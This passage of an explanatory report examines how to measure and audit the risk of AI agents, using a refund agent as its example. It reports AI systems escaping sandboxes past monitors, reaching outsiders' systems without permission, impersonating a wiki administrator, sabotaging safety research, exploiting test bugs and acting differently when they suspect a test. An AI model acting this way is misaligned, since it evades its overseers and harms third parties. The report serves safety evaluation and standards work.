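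| The agent keeps to its limits | The contract, using forbidden calls sent straight to the payment system | Pass or fail for each limit |
| The agent resists attack | The test method and pass mark in the contract | A success rate for a stated amount of effort by the attackers |
| The version in service is the one tested | The vendor's change records and the shop's logs | A match or mismatch on the days checked |
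| The vendor manages its AI risks | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate for the vendor |
| The agent is safe | No approved standard that defines this for agents | None |

The auditor will need access that the shop may not have. Staufer and colleagues note that the developer of a business platform can't foresee every use of an agent, and the business that runs the agent can't inspect the underlying model. The contract should therefore let the shop's auditor see the vendor's logs, settings and retest results, and require the vendor to get version records from the model's supplier.

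A vendor that pays for its own review can look for a lenient reviewer, so the shop should choose the reviewer. A small shop could share the cost with the vendor's other customers, who would all benefit from a check of the model and scaffold. Each shop would still have to test its own limits, because one shop's payment system may block a £100.01 refund that another's allows.

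## Judging whether the indicators capture real risk

How much harm an agent is likely to do depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, what it can reach, and how much damage its actions cause. The shop's owner may still not know this about the refund agent after an auditor has confirmed its completion score and checked all its limits.

### Four parts of an agent's risk

Capability is what an agent can do if it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Exposure is what it can reach, including tools, data and people. Consequence is the harm that results, who suffers it, and whether anyone can undo it. A rough formula connects them:

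Expected harm = opportunities × propensity × capability × exposure × consequence

Here propensity is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action, capability is the chance that it has the skill to succeed, exposure is the chance that no barrier stops it, and consequence is the average loss. Because these terms are multiplied, a zero in any one makes the product zero and hides the size of the others. In the shop's invented attack test, the agent tried to send money to a different card in 9 of 100 attempts, and the payment system blocked all nine. The shop lost nothing because exposure was low. If a technician changes the permission that blocks these payments, losses could start the same day, even though the agent behaves as before.

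UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes a test in which a model was better than earlier models at escaping a sandbox but usually refused to try. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, UK AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusals were evenly spread, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). An equally skilled model that refused only 10% of the time would do so in about 41%. Readers need both the 45% success rate, which measures capability, and the 64% refusal rate, which measures propensity, because the 16% figure combines the two.

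METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity, which roughly match capability, propensity and exposure.

People who argue about incidents often focus on one part of what happened and leave out the rest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress that Claude's unauthorised access to outsiders' systems was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that account. Anthropic's chief executive agreed that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration gave the models an internet connection, but it does not explain why they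 used it as they did, which is a question about propensity.

### What the proposed indicators cover

The table below goes by the headings, scopes and summaries that the standards bodies publish. The full texts may cover more.

| Text | Capability | Propensity | Exposure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.46 | Perception, planning, memory, execution | – | – | – |
| F.ACAIA-B (draft) | Task performance and general abilities | – | – | – |
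| Y.EI-AIS (draft) | Accuracy, efficiency, collaboration | Partly, under robustness and security | – | – |
| XSTR.sem-AIA (draft) | – | Partly, as the response to attack | Possibly, under action | – |
| X.S-AIAI and X.sr-AIapi (drafts) | – | – | Calls to tools, and combinations of calls | – |
| XSTR.magAI-behavior (draft) | – | Unintended behaviour | – | Partly, as effects on security |
| Singapore's framework | Task completion, tool use | Following policy | Access to data and systems | Tolerance for error, reversibility |

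Capability has the best coverage, probably because it is the easiest to measure. An evaluator sets a task and counts the successes.

The planned indicators measure propensity mainly as resistance to attackers, so they will show more about how an agent behaves under attack than about how it behaves otherwise. No attacker was steering the agents in UK AISI's July test, so an attack success rate would not have captured their behaviour.

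The drafts call for restricting exposure but not for measuring it. A simple indicator would be an inventory of what an agent can do. For the refund agent, it would list read access to every order, write access to one payment system, and a payout limit of £4,000 a day.

The indicators cover consequence least well. Singapore's framework includes it but offers no scale, and judging by its headings, F.748.46 would give the refund agent the same score if the shop raised the agent's limit from £100 to £100,000. The shop can add three figures of its own: the most it could lose before someone stops the agent, how long a typical mistake takes to fix, and how many people one mistake affects.

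### What a clean test can rule out

Serious failures are usually rare, which makes the propensity for them hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator runs the agent 300 times and sees no harmful action. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

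(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A clean result in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million actions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to tell. For any large number of clean trials n, the upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million actions | Cost at 10p per trial |
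|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | £30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | £300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | £3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | £300,000 |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how many tasks the agent handles. A shop that pays 60 refunds a day would have about 219 failures a year, and staff could probably correct most of them. A vendor whose agent serves 1,000 such shops would handle a million refunds in 17 days. The vendor therefore needs a much larger test than any one customer does, but each customer may ask only for a test large enough for its own shop.

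The limit also rises quickly if the test records even one failure or the graders miss some. One failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%. If the graders notice only 60% of failures, recording none in 300 trials gives a limit of about 1.7%, the same as 180 trials with perfect grading.

Developers can run far larger tests than a shop can. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes in its notes a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 for predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its deployment. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, and its predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The method could not detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it could miss one that happens almost five times in a million messages.

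All of these limits assume that the agent will meet the same kinds of situation in service as in the test. Suppose 5% of live conversations involve something that no script contains, such as a forged notice from the courier, and the agent fails in 40% of them. Its live failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the limit, and the evaluator would never discover this by rerunning the old scripts. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for inputs that make the agent fail and then repeat them. The test results also stop being a reliable guide to live performance when the agent's model changes.

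An agent's failure rate can depend heavily on the setting. When Anthropic searched its own transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, so the four known incidents amount to one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. In UK AISI's July test, by contrast, one of Anthropic's models took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Both figures can be correct, because the first averages over a vast number of mostly harmless jobs and the second comes from a single security test. An insurer that used the average to price cover for a security-testing agent would probably charge too little.

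Evidence from actual use avoids part of this problem because it comes from real conditions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on the fact that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But the lack of known incidents is evidence only against failures that someone would have noticed and reported.

### When the model suspects a test

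Even a test that closely copies real conditions can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes the concern that a model might deliberately underperform on safety tests or appear better aligned than it is, either to get deployed or to avoid further training that would change it.

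*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test during 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

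UK AISI's December report found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Ifeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

It is easy to read too much into the 96% figure. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test can act exactly as it would in real use. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

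A second figure for the same model is closer to what an evaluator needs. In Anthropic's own audits, a judge using readings of the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. It could have made the model more careful, less careful, or neither on average.

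The limit depends heavily on that missing estimate. Suppose a model completes 300 clean trials and suspects a test in 96% of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all 300 trials count and the limit stays at 1%. If suspicion always makes it behave well, only the other 12 trials are evidence of how it behaves in service, and the limit rises to 22%. Neither extreme is likely, but the clean result is consistent with both. The 96% figure therefore makes Mythos 5.2's good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but it is not evidence that the model behaves badly in service.

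Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse in a test than it would be in service. This was a possible defence of Mythos 5 after the July test, but replays by Järviniemi and colleagues undermined it. They found similar results in models from other developers. A model that is used to being tested may also mistake a real customer for an invented one, which is a danger for anyone running an agent in service.

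The best way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to measure the effect directly. An evaluator can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, or use access to the model's internals to weaken the activity associated with recognising one, and compare the model's behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to internals because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless in them and act differently once deployed. Few vendors of refund agents could offer this access, since they buy their models from other companies.

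The shop can more easily compare the agent's errors on scripted and live requests during the gradual rollout. If the agent gets 3 of 300 scripted requests wrong and 12 of 300 live ones, the gap is 3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.5, so it is probably real. The shop can't tell from this comparison whether the agent recognised the scripts or the scripts were too easy, but it should stop relying on them in either case.

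Evaluators should also state the limits of clean results, as UK AISI did for two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models never would in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the test and the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios. In another UK AISI test, though, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

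### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. It gave three reasons, which concern capability (the models probably lack strong hidden abilities), propensity (severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely), and exposure (safeguards would probably stop most of the harm). The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

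Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

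Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A companion review conducted with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Its result was slightly more worrying, though, because it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

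A finding of low risk that rests on limited capability soon goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) had already faced this difficulty in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the runs where it did this.

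The case for the refund agent is stronger because it rests on exposure. Two tools, a £100 limit and a daily ceiling will restrain a more capable model about as well as the present one, as long as nobody gives the agent another tool. Anyone who signs a statement that an agent is safe should record which of the four parts it depends on, so that others can tell what change would invalidate it. On timing, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that assessing a company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

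### Harms that one agent's scores miss

Most proposed indicators describe one agent, one task and one user. Some harms arise only with several agents or over thousands of tasks, and others affect people who never dealt with the agent.

Agents can fail together even when each follows its own rules. Suppose the refund agent pays once the courier's agent reports a return, and the courier's agent reports a return once the refund agent has booked a collection. Each treats the other's message as confirmation, so the shop refunds a kettle that the customer still has. Both agents would pass separate tests, and only a test that runs them together would reveal the error.

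Many copies of one agent can also fail at once. If a fault in a shared model hits 1,000 shops on the same day, the total loss can reach £4 million even if each shop's £4,000 ceiling works as planned. Each shop would see only its own loss, so the vendor has to add up the failures across its customers.

AI agents have already worked together in ways nobody intended. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks together. From late May, some of them edited under the name of one of the wiki's administrators, in one case through an account whose name differed from the administrator's only by a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. If each agent had been scored on task completion, its score might even have risen as a result.

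Small errors that add up are harder to notice than a dramatic incident. If the refund agent pays 50p too much on every refund, the daily total rises from £2,100 to £2,130, far below the level at which the shop investigates. Over a year the shop loses £10,950. A tester who accepts any refund within £1 of the right amount would score all of these payments as correct. The shop could catch the overpayments by recalculating a month's refunds from the policy and comparing the totals.

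The wiki's owner was an outsider to OpenAI's work, as was the software maintainer whom an agent targeted in the July test. Outsiders can also be harmed in ordinary commerce, where the harm is less noticeable. Suppose the shop's agent accepts customers' word that their parcels never arrived, and the courier fines the driver each time. The driver loses wages, but every indicator looks good because the customers are satisfied, the shop recovers its money from the courier, and the records match the policy.

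An agent can harm outsiders by serving its user too well. In high-stakes simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed agents helping users to commit fraud. A satisfaction survey would show only that the user was happy. To learn about harm to outsiders, a shop has to give them a way to complain, then count the complaints for each agent.

Incident data should correct for gaps like these, but they are sparse. Moody counted three major cases by September 2026 in which agents had escaped their sandboxes and taken unauthorised actions, and reported that OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki for many months before the public did. In Senate testimony that month on a separate incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, METR's president argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's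 testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The three cases show that such harms happen in practice, but they are of almost no use for estimating how often agents fail, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents were given.

### ITU's planned report on unintended behaviour

One of the 25 agent items in ITU's security programme, XSTR.magAI-behavior, deals directly with this kind of harm. ITU began work on it in June 2026. It is planned to cover "emergent, misaligned and multi-objective behaviours" in advanced AI systems, including multi-agent systems, and their implications for cybersecurity. Emergent behaviour arises from a combination of parts without anyone having designed it. The text will concentrate on machine-learning systems in critical environments and propose controls for both single agents and groups of agents.

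ITU bases the item on evidence from system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and on a one-to-one correspondence between the mathematical problem of making a decision with several criteria and that of making a group decision when members disagree. For example, an agent with three goals faces much the same problem as a committee of three voters.

An illustration with the refund agent makes the idea more concrete. Suppose it has three goals, which rank its options for a doubtful claim like this:

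| Goal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please the customer | Pay | Send to staff | Refuse |
| Avoid wrong payments | Send to staff | Refuse | Pay |
| Close the case quickly | Refuse | Pay | Send to staff |

Paying the claim beats sending it to staff on two of the three goals, sending it to staff beats refusing it on two, and refusing beats paying on two, so no option beats both of the others. The agent ends up refusing if it first compares paying with sending the claim to staff, but it ends up paying if it first compares sending the claim to staff with refusing. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in the 18th century. The same table could describe three agents with one goal each, which may be why ITU covers single agents and groups of agents in one text.

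An agent with a cycle like this could pass a separate test of each goal and still give inconsistent answers to identical claims. The shop could prevent this by ranking the goals so that avoiding wrong payments always comes first. But a language model does not literally hold votes, and its goals are rarely so explicit, so the theory may be more useful for designing rules than for predicting behaviour.

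The item fills a gap in the programme but is unlikely to give evaluators a test. In its summary, ITU promises controls but mentions no indicators, and an XSTR text will contain no requirements. Part of the item's evidence also has the same weakness as the system cards, whose clean results come from models that increasingly identify their situation as a possible test.

### Whether to standardise measures now

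Given these gaps, some researchers think it is too early to build formal checks on today's measures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because, she argues, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She wants developers to publish the evidence first, so that others can work out what a good standard would measure.

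She is mainly concerned about loss of control, a much larger danger than a wrong refund. Her concern still applies to agent standards in general, because a conformity mark can give false assurance about whatever the indicators leave out. CAISI's position on security tests leads to a related objection, that a fixed measure goes out of date.

On the other side, the Shanghai association SAIAS and Du want common measures so that people can compare results, and NIST started its agent initiative partly because it feared a fragmented market. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) urgently calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. That supports investing in measurement, but not necessarily approving any existing indicator.

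Recent experience supports the critics' concern about gaming. UK AISI built a monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, and treats the amount it finds as a lower limit because the monitor may miss cases. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. These models were not responding to a formal standard, but a certificate would give developers another reason to train for the score.

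The critics are also right about false assurance, as shown by the airline benchmark that rewarded an agent for doing nothing. But that example also supports the defenders, because researchers found the flaw in a shared public test that anyone could inspect. CAISI could repair AgentDojo for the same reason, whereas Epoch AI could not judge four benchmarks because their makers had published too little. A common standard helps expose such flaws only if outsiders can read the tests and results, which ITU's restricted drafts don't allow.

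Whether a standard can be revised in time depends on the body that wrote it. Singapore updated its framework within about four months. ITU's alternative process can approve a finished text in weeks. But X.2211 is on the traditional route and will have waited at least seven months, a period in which the leading models changed several times.

Shared definitions, denominators, log formats and incident reports are worth agreeing on now, because they make results comparable without requiring a judgment that any agent is safe, and better tests can use them later. The case for waiting is stronger for fixed attack lists, overall scores and universal pass marks, where early choices do the most damage. Standards bodies that include them should give them an expiry date.

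Buyers need to take the same care with their contracts, because a contract that names the March 2025 edition of F.748.46 will keep that edition's indicators in force after ITU replaces them, unless the buyer also specifies when the clause lapses.
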